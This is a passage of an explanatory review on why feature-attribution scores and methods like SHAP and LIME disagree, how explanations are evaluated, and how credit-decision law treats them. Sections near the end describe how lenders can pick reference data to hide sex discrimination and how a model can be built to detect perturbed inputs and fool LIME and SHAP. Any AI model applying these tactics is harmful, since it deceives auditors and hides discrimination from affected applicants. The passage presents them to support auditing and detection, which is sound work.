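Explanation A has a perfect infidelity score but ranks last on the other two scores, and all three are calculated correctly. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output most, but features 1 and 2 together produce an output of only 1 when the other two are missing. The winner on a single score can also change with the number of features removed. If comprehensiveness removed only the top feature, the output would fall by 12, 3 and 2, and A would come first.

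### Choosing a score by its purpose

Shanklin and colleagues describe a score by three choices: which altered inputs it uses, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the responses into one number. They rewrite eight existing scores in this form and ask why the scores conflict. Their preferred answer is that everyone agrees an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model, but an attribution doesn't fix what the claim is. "Features 1 and 2 matter most" could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues prefer this answer to two others, that people disagree about what faithfulness is or that they are measuring the same thing with different errors.

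If this is right, no score is best in general. An evaluator has to justify the three choices based on what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves.

The paper tries this on American credit denials, where the lender must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking these reasons by grouping related features into factors, comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant, and naming the factors with the largest Shapley values.

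A notice should show people where they fell short of approval, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The bank's illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every measure. One example in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score, but the other compares them with all applicants, so the rules permit a reference near the threshold without requiring it.

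Knowing the purpose of an explanation doesn't settle how to handle interactions between factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

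Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this problem, but it would miss some penalties that either of two factors can trigger. When both factors are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether to rank factors this way.

### How much the scores disagree in practice

Scores also conflict on real models. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of a network's prediction for one sentence from a film review. LIME ranked last on sufficiency but first on another score, the share of words one must delete before the prediction flips. The reverse was true of a method that omits one word at a time.

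The largest comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), applied 17 explanation methods and 20 scores to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Across different datasets and networks, this made 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the scores were meant to measure faithfulness, and the others measured stability or simplicity.

On images, three of the faithfulness scores ranked one attention-based method first of 17, and a fourth ranked it last. Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks that different scores gave a method were closer together than random ranks would be. For four methods, including occlusion and gradient times input, the ranks were closer in only about 27% of cases. The scores agreed much more often about KernelSHAP, but mostly that it was poor, with ten of the 11 faithfulness scores ranking it 11th or lower.

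Some scores conflict because they resemble particular explanation methods. Occlusion, which covers whole regions of an image, ranked third on a score that alters whole regions but 15th on deletion, which removes pixels in small batches. Others conflict because one corrects a fault in another. ROAD, which fills in missing pixels to keep the image similar to those the network was trained on, correlated negatively with the older scores that remove pixels step by step.

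Klein and colleagues recommend using many different scores, averaging each method's ranks and reporting how widely they vary. This is safer than relying on one score, and it makes disagreement visible. But if ROAD corrects a real fault, it makes more sense to drop the faulty scores than to average them with ROAD. The average also depends on how many similar scores are included. Klein and colleagues suggest starting with Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They describe it as consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability, but its average faithfulness rank was between five and six out of 17 on images and eight out of 14 on point clouds, which is slightly below the middle.

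*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that read documents such as forms and receipts. It used 17 scores and eight datasets, and calculated the rank correlations between the scores. Five faithfulness scores, including sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, correlated strongly with each other. A sixth correlated moderately with those five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with any other faithfulness score.

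The last result seems to reflect faulty measurement more than a difference over what an explanation claims. Monotonicity was either 0 or 1 in this study, and nearly always 0 because slight noise was enough to make an explanation fail. Infidelity gave almost the same value to 11 of the 13 methods. Saifullah and colleagues judged both scores unsuitable for their setting. Shanklin and colleagues' account explains why well-made scores can conflict, but an evaluator also has to check whether a score works at all.

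The strong correlations are less reassuring than they seem because the scores that remove features all used the same feature groups and replacement values, as did the explanation methods. The shared setup may also have helped occlusion, which replaces groups of features with reference values and scored as the most faithful method overall.

### Testing the scores

Chan and colleagues tried to find out which scores deserve trust. They defined a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher:

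D(F) = P(F rates u above v | u is more faithful than v).

Measuring this requires pairs of explanations for which the more faithful one is already known. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox, since anyone who could identify such pairs would hardly need the score. They instead paired the output of a real method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, with random numbers, and assumed that the real method was very likely to be more faithful. They made 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two kinds of network, BERT (a transformer) and a smaller convolutional network. The last column of the table gives the average number of times the model must run to score an explanation.

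| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity, as a correlation | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between a word's importance and the output without it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the prediction flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
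| Whether deleting the top word flips the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were among the most diagnostic scores and needed few runs. The last score did far worse than chance because deleting one word rarely flips a prediction. When it doesn't, both explanations get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. Monotonicity did well here and badly on documents, but the two studies calculated it differently, so a score's name isn't enough to identify it.

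Even the best score rated random numbers at least as highly as a real method's explanation in almost a quarter of cases. In those cases, the score may have been wrong, or the method's explanation may have been no better than random. We can't tell which from this test, so it has the same blame problem as the known-answer tests.

Chan and colleagues prove that the error in their estimate is smaller than the chance that a random explanation is at least as faithful as a real method's. But they assume this chance is small without measuring it. Their test is also much easier than the choice a user faces between, for example, SHAP and LIME. A score that can tell a real method's explanation from random numbers may not be able to tell which of two real methods is more faithful. Rawal and colleagues used random numbers in a similar way when they tested AXE, so their comparison has the same limit.

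A stricter test would use a model whose right explanation is known. Chan and colleagues suggest linear regression for future work. But even a linear model has two right explanations, one giving its coefficients and the other giving each feature's contribution to the prediction. Which one scores higher under deletion depends on the value used to replace deleted features. Deletion would therefore pass a test based on coefficients with one replacement value and fail it with another, and a test based on contributions could reverse those results.

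### Where the regress stops

Someone can always ask why a standard is right, so one could keep testing the scores, and then the tests themselves. This ends when the user's question is specific enough that running the model would answer it.

Suppose a user of the four-feature model can correct only one feature and wants to know which correction would change the output most. Removing each feature in turn shows that it is feature 1. Another user may want to know whether features 2 and 3 are enough to keep the output above 10. Running the model with only those two gives 7, so they are not. Each user needs only the score that matches their question, so the scores no longer conflict for either of them.

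Calculating the answer directly takes too much computation when there are many features. Nobody can try every group of ten features out of 200, for example. The score is then an estimate of a definite quantity, and engineers can check it on smaller groups where they can calculate the answer in full.

A purpose can also be too vague to decide between explanations, as in the credit notice example. Everyone in that example already knows how the model responds to each factor. More tests of the model wouldn't show whether the notice should divide responsibility for the denial or direct the applicant to the most useful correction. Someone has to choose which aim comes first and explain the choice.

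### Averaging the explanations

Some researchers try to avoid choosing by combining the methods. This can go wrong even if every method is right. The linear model f = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, at the input (1, 5), had three correct attributions in an earlier section:

| What the attribution reports | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Contribution relative to zero | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Contribution relative to the average person | −1.4 | 0.3 |
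| Average of the three | 0 | 0.7 |

The average gives x₁ a score of zero, although x₁ has the larger coefficient and is important in all three attributions. Averaging makes sense when methods estimate the same quantity with different errors. These three methods measure different quantities, so their average doesn't measure any of them.

Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, compared six ways of combining explanations. They made four artificial datasets with 20 to 75 features, of which three or four determined the outcome. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset and applied six explanation methods, including LIME, Shapley values and permutation importance. They expected a good combination to rank all the relevant features in its top five.

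Their own formula rescales each method's attributions to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies them by two weights:

weight for the model = (2 × AUC − 1)²,

weight for the prediction = (2p − 1)².

AUC measures how well the model separates two classes (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and p is the probability the model gives to a class. A model with an AUC of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.64, and one with an AUC of 0.6 gets 0.04. Methods that describe the whole model rather than one prediction use only the AUC-based weight.

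The plain average found nearly all the relevant features, and the new formula did slightly better. For one random forest, the formula found all three relevant features, while the average missed one. Averaging the features' ranks succeeded in only two of 20 tests. Voting, which counts how often a feature appears near the top, did better than averaging ranks. But when several methods repeatedly ranked an irrelevant feature just behind the important ones, that feature got votes from all of them.

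Banegas-Luna and colleagues credit the formula's success with one poor model to the low weight it gave that model, but the weight can't be the reason. They combined explanations separately for each model, so the weight multiplied every feature's score by the same number and left the features' order unchanged. The rescaling is a more likely cause, but when applied to signed attributions, it gives 0 to the feature that counted most strongly against the prediction, even if that feature had the largest effect.

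The study also scored explanations against the rule that generated the data. One of its nearest-neighbour models had an AUC of about 0.6, so it may well have relied on irrelevant features. If it did, a faithful explanation would have scored lower for naming them. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the methods find patterns in data than of how well they explain a model.

Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* proposes a different weighting, called AGREE. It moves gradually from the case being explained to a similar one near the boundary between two classes, and measures how closely changes in the explanation match changes in the input. Methods with a closer match get more weight. This rewards smooth explanations, which are not necessarily faithful. If a model changes its behaviour suddenly at an income of 30,000, a faithful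 explanation should change suddenly there too.

Pirie compared four strategies by infidelity: keeping only the smoothest explanation, taking the median, taking the plain average and taking the weighted average. The two averages consistently did best. But infidelity is a squared error, so an average of several attributions can't have a higher infidelity than those attributions have on average. Explanations B and C of the four-feature model had infidelities of 25.5 and 28, with a mean of 26.75. Averaging their attributions gives (2, 2.5, 3.5, 2), with an infidelity of 25.875. This is lower than the mean but higher than B's infidelity, and the averaged explanation still attributes only 2 to the feature whose removal lowers the model's output by 12. A good result for averaging may therefore show only that errors partly cancelled.

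### Training a model so that methods agree

One can also change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train a network to predict accurately and, at the same time, to get similar attributions from two methods. Their technique is called PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). In effect, training minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × [μ × s + (1 − μ) × p],

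where s is the rank correlation between the two attributions and p is the ordinary correlation. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement, and μ balances the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement, but its description and results fit the minus sign.)

Schwarzschild and colleagues used two methods, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They treat the first as the slope at the input and the second as the average slope along a path to the input, so the two match everywhere if the model is linear. They trained small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. The share also rose from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training.

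Agreement came with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was under two percentage points on a dataset about electricity prices, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

To check whether the methods had started to agree on meaningless explanations, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data and counted how often one appeared among an explanation's top five. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate was 11.8% after normal training and 9.1% after training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, it fell from 43.1% to under 1%. The test shows that the methods still ignored useless features, but not that they ranked the useful ones correctly.

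The networks became more linear, but that alone doesn't explain the gain in agreement, because another technique, weight decay, also made networks more linear and hardly improved agreement.

PEAR may suit a lender that hasn't yet chosen a model and will accept slightly less accuracy for more consistent explanations. It can't help an applicant whom a model has already rejected, because retraining produces a different model. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that agreement can serve as a sanity check, but it is a weaker check after PEAR training because the network has learned to produce agreement whether or not the methods describe it well.

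### When agreement counts as evidence

The philosopher Uwe Peters argued in 2024 that agreement among several imperfect explanation methods can justify confidence in what they agree on. Similarly, people trust a temperature reading more when two thermometers of different designs both show it. The objection is that methods with the same assumptions can make the same mistakes.

How much this matters depends on how many errors the methods share. Suppose each method gets the direction of a feature's effect right 80% of the time. The table shows how often the methods are right when they all agree. In the middle row, something misleads every method at once in 10% of cases, and each method's other errors are independent.

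| Errors | Two methods agree | Five methods agree |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 94% | 99.9% |
| Half shared | 86% | 83% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% |

Peters's argument is strong in the first row and fails in the last. In the middle row, agreement among five methods is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two. Adding methods makes it more likely that one will make an independent mistake and prevent a correct consensus, but shared mistakes still produce unanimous agreement.

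Explanation methods share assumptions. Han and colleagues showed that many of them fit a linear model around the input. The attributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients must also add up to the change in output, so the two methods always agree about a one-feature model when they use the same reference input. As the earlier income example showed, an applicant can't tell from that agreement whether a higher income would help.

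A user may not notice that two methods are closely related. Someone who ran only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on the COMPAS records would have seen them agree, although other methods disagreed with both. Users can't reliably identify such relationships from the methods' names. Klein and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT received very similar rankings from the scores, though they are calculated differently, while three methods from the SHAP family did not.

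Agreement is good evidence when the methods address the same question, have each beaten chance on it in known-answer tests, and tend to fail for different reasons. It also matters that they could have disagreed about the case at hand. If SHAP gives a feature a positive attribution because the altered inputs are unrealistic, KernelSHAP run on the same inputs will probably repeat the mistake. A better way to check whether the model responds to the feature is to change it to another realistic value and run the model again.

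Agreement between methods that address different questions is also useful because the user doesn't have to choose between the questions. Suppose BMI counts towards a diabetes diagnosis whether the doctor compares the patient with the average person, a healthy person or someone just below the threshold. The doctor can then tell the patient that BMI raised the predicted risk without first deciding which comparison is right.

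## Who should choose when the provider of the explanation has an interest in it?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, where everyone wants the most useful explanation, from adversarial ones, where the recipient might use the explanation to challenge the decision. A doctor who finds that BMI raised a patient's risk under every comparison is in a cooperative situation and has no reason to hide the result. A lender that has rejected an applicant is in an adversarial one and may well prefer some explanations to others. Someone who gives explanations for years has a reputation to protect, but a rejected applicant usually gets one explanation and has no means of testing it.

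### Choosing among correct explanations

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways a provider can get a convenient explanation without changing the model. The provider can switch to another method, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance, such as LIME, until it produces a suitable result. Applicants who compared their explanations might notice a switch of method, because the explanations could look quite different, but they would be less likely to notice the other two tactics.

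Bordt and colleagues' main example uses counterfactual explanations, which name changes to the input that would reverse the decision. They ran ten algorithms on one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset, and nine found an explanation. One explanation changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including age and sex. A lender could send the advice about the bank account if it wanted this applicant back, or the list of 14 changes if it didn't. Bordt and colleagues also found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data.

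Providers could favor an explanation for several reasons. An employer could tell rejected applicants that they needed to know Python, then show them an advertisement for a Python course. A manufacturer could pick the explanation of a car crash that blames the driver. Researchers have mostly studied fairwashing, in which a provider gives an explanation that hides a model's use of a feature it should not use.

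An invented example shows how little effort this can take. A lender's model scores applicants by taking their income in thousands and subtracting 20 if they are women. It approves scores of at least 30, so a woman who earns 40,000 scores 20 and is rejected. Half of the applicants are women, and the average income is 45,000 for both women and men. The lender explains the rejection with SHAP and can choose the reference inputs.

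| Reference inputs | Contribution of income | Contribution of sex | Gap to the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| Women only | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Both rows are correct. With women as the reference, sex contributes nothing because every woman loses the same 20 points. The lender could defend this choice by saying it compares applicants with people like themselves. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated dataset with two groups, where changing the reference data moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

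The lender could also tell the woman that she would have been approved with an income of 50,000, without mentioning that she would have been approved if she were a man. A test of faithfulness can't detect this omission, since the statement about income is true.

### A model built to mislead LIME and SHAP

A provider that controls the model can go further and build it so that its explanations mislead. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) combined a biased model with a harmless one and a detector that tells real cases from altered copies. Real people get the biased model's decision, while the altered copies get the harmless model's output, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless model.

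The tests used three datasets and models that relied only on race or only on gender. The harmless model used a decoy feature instead. For the two crime datasets, the decoy was an artificial feature unrelated to race, and for German credit it was the size of the loan payments relative to income. The table gives the results with one decoy.

| Dataset | Protected feature | Lost first place in LIME | Lost first place in SHAP | Decisions unchanged by the SHAP attack |
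|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to mislead LIME kept all the biased decisions. Those built to mislead SHAP lost some of them, as the last column shows. On Communities and Crime, the combined model gave a different answer from the biased one in a quarter of real cases, presumably because the detector mistook them for altered copies. Part of the bias was therefore removed, not just hidden. SHAP was also harder to mislead with two decoys. The protected feature then lost first place in only 67% of cases in COMPAS and 71% in Communities and Crime.

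The models built to mislead LIME didn't mislead SHAP, so an auditor who ran both methods would have seen them disagree, which would have been a useful warning. But auditors can't rely on seeing such a disagreement, because some of the models built to mislead SHAP also misled LIME.

### Can a score detect the deception?

Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten of these models to test AXE, their score for explanations. AXE measures how well the features named in an explanation predict the model's output from similar real cases. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand. One set correctly named the protected feature as the most important, and the others named a decoy. A score passed if it rated the correct set above the others.

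AXE passed for all ten models, the prediction gap on important features for seven, and the prediction gap on unimportant features for three. On the German credit model built to mislead LIME, AXE gave the true explanations 1.00 and the false ones 0.68, while the prediction gap on important features gave them 0.03 and 0.15. That gap relies on altered inputs, as LIME does, so the model misleads it in the same way.

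Even the seven passes overstate how well the prediction gap performed. Rawal and colleagues also scored explanations that named some other feature, neither protected nor a decoy. When those are included, the prediction gap put the protected feature clearly first for only four models, all trained on Communities and Crime. AXE put it first for all ten, by at least 0.17.

The test suited AXE, however, because each model decided real cases almost entirely by one feature, which was therefore bound to predict the decisions nearly perfectly. A lender that discriminates is more likely to use sex as one input among many, and AXE might then give a higher score to an explanation that names another feature. AXE can also rate an ignored feature above one that the model uses, as the example of the lender and the city districts showed. Its perfect record is good evidence that it resists this trick, but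 not that it would expose discrimination in general.

### What an expert, a test or an auditor could find out

A domain expert who sees only the explanation can't detect the deception. In one COMPAS case, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and gave the decoy 0.42. A judge might wonder why an unfamiliar feature mattered so much, but a loan officer would see nothing odd in the German credit explanations, because lenders normally care about loan payments relative to income. Similarly, the law students approved a biased bail model after reading a misleading explanation of it.

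A known-answer test doesn't help much either, because it evaluates the explanation method and the applicant's complaint is about one lender's model. LIME could pass every such test on honestly built models and still describe this lender's model wrongly, because the provider designed that model to defeat LIME.

An evaluation score can help, but the auditor who computes it needs the model's outputs and data that the lender did not select. The auditor also needs a rival explanation to compare with the lender's. An auditor who suspects sex discrimination could write an explanation that names sex as a factor, as Rawal and colleagues did for their test, and see which of the two scores higher.

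Bordt and colleagues think an examiner with this much access should ignore the lender's explanation and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner chooses. This would work well against the models in the attack, because they are useful to the lender only if they discriminate against real people. Changing the sex on a real application and running the model again is a more precise test, but the altered application has to look real, or the detector may send it to the harmless model. Checking the results against the lender's past decisions is safer.

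They call explanations useless once an examiner can query the model. That is too strong, because an examiner can use an explanation to decide which of a hundred features to test first, and applicants who can't query the model still need a reason. They also concede that researchers don't yet know everything that queries can establish. With full access to the code and training data, an examiner could check that the lender ran SHAP properly, but could not show that comparing women only with women was the wrong choice, because that depends on what the applicant is entitled to know.

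### What a court asked its expert

A dispute in Austria shows how a court may use an expert. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because it considered her credit standing too low, based on an automated rating by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked the agency how it had reached the rating. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people subject to such automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had not given her this information. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that the agency had already disclosed enough, although it had disclosed nothing further.

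The customer challenged this before Vienna's administrative court, which asked the EU's highest court for guidance. In its request, the Vienna court noted that the agency claimed to have given her a particularly good rating (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). This plainly contradicted the operator's refusal, and the court thought it highly likely that the agency's information was false.

The court appointed an expert, a university professor, and asked him whether specialists could work out exactly what the 2019 ruling required. It did not ask him to choose between explanations. The ruling had ordered the agency to provide meaningful information without saying what that meant in practice, and Austrian law allows the enforcement of such an order only if specialists can determine its exact requirements.

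He concluded that they could, and that the agency had to disclose at least four things:

- the facts about the customer that went into the rating
- the number it assigned to each fact
- the ranges within which a different fact would have received the same number
- a formula that turns these numbers into her actual rating

He also proposed a way to check the agency's answer. The agency would list at least 100 other ratings it had calculated by the same rule, from the six months before and after hers, and document them in the same way. Alternatively, the court could choose at least 25 of them for the agency to document. The agency would have to justify every rating that didn't match the formula, and if doubts remained, an expert would get access to its computer systems.

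This is much closer to a test than to a judgment of plausibility, because it checks whether the formula produces the ratings that the agency issued, not whether it makes sense as a way of rating people. An agency could still pass with a false formula if it replaced a forbidden feature with one that matched it in all the documented cases. Access to the systems would let the expert detect this, but under the professor's proposal the expert gets access only if the comparison has already raised doubts.

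### What EU law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The professor's formula would probably not be a sufficient explanation by itself, but it could help a court check one.

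The judgment also covers cases where the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company must then give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which, rather than the company, weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could also appoint an expert to examine the material.

The judgment doesn't set a standard for choosing between conflicting explanations. The words "actually applied" rule out false explanations, and the woman in the invented example would have to learn that the lender used her sex. An explanation that compared her only with other women would probably fail because it wouldn't show this. But the judgment doesn't determine whether she should be told that her sex lowered her score by 10 points, compared with all applicants, or by 20, compared with men.

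The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, gives the example of a customer who asks whether having one fewer credit card would have secured the phone contract. Anyone with access to the model can check such an explanation, but the company still chooses which of perhaps 100 possible changes to mention.

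So far, national courts have dealt with companies that disclose too little. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that a credit agency had given inadequate information about its automated decisions. A court can reach that conclusion without comparing two explanations.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives individuals a separate right to an explanation, which was not in the draft that Bordt and colleagues examined in 2022. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give a clear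 and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it matters most when a person made the final decision with a model's help.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 starts to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. A postponement could limit the article's practical effect for a time, even if its wording stays the same, because the right it grants depends on which systems count as high-risk.

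Article 86 also has no rule for choosing between conflicting explanations. It requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision but gives no method for identifying them, and SHAP and LIME often identify different features as the main ones. Under both texts, the organisation that made the decision writes the first explanation, and a court or regulator gets involved only if someone complains.

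Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in each situation, giving the people affected a say, and to require independent audits. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their method and its settings. With disclosure, the applicant's lawyer could have seen that the invented lender compared women only with women and asked for the comparison with men, though disclosure wouldn't have stopped the lender from choosing that comparison.
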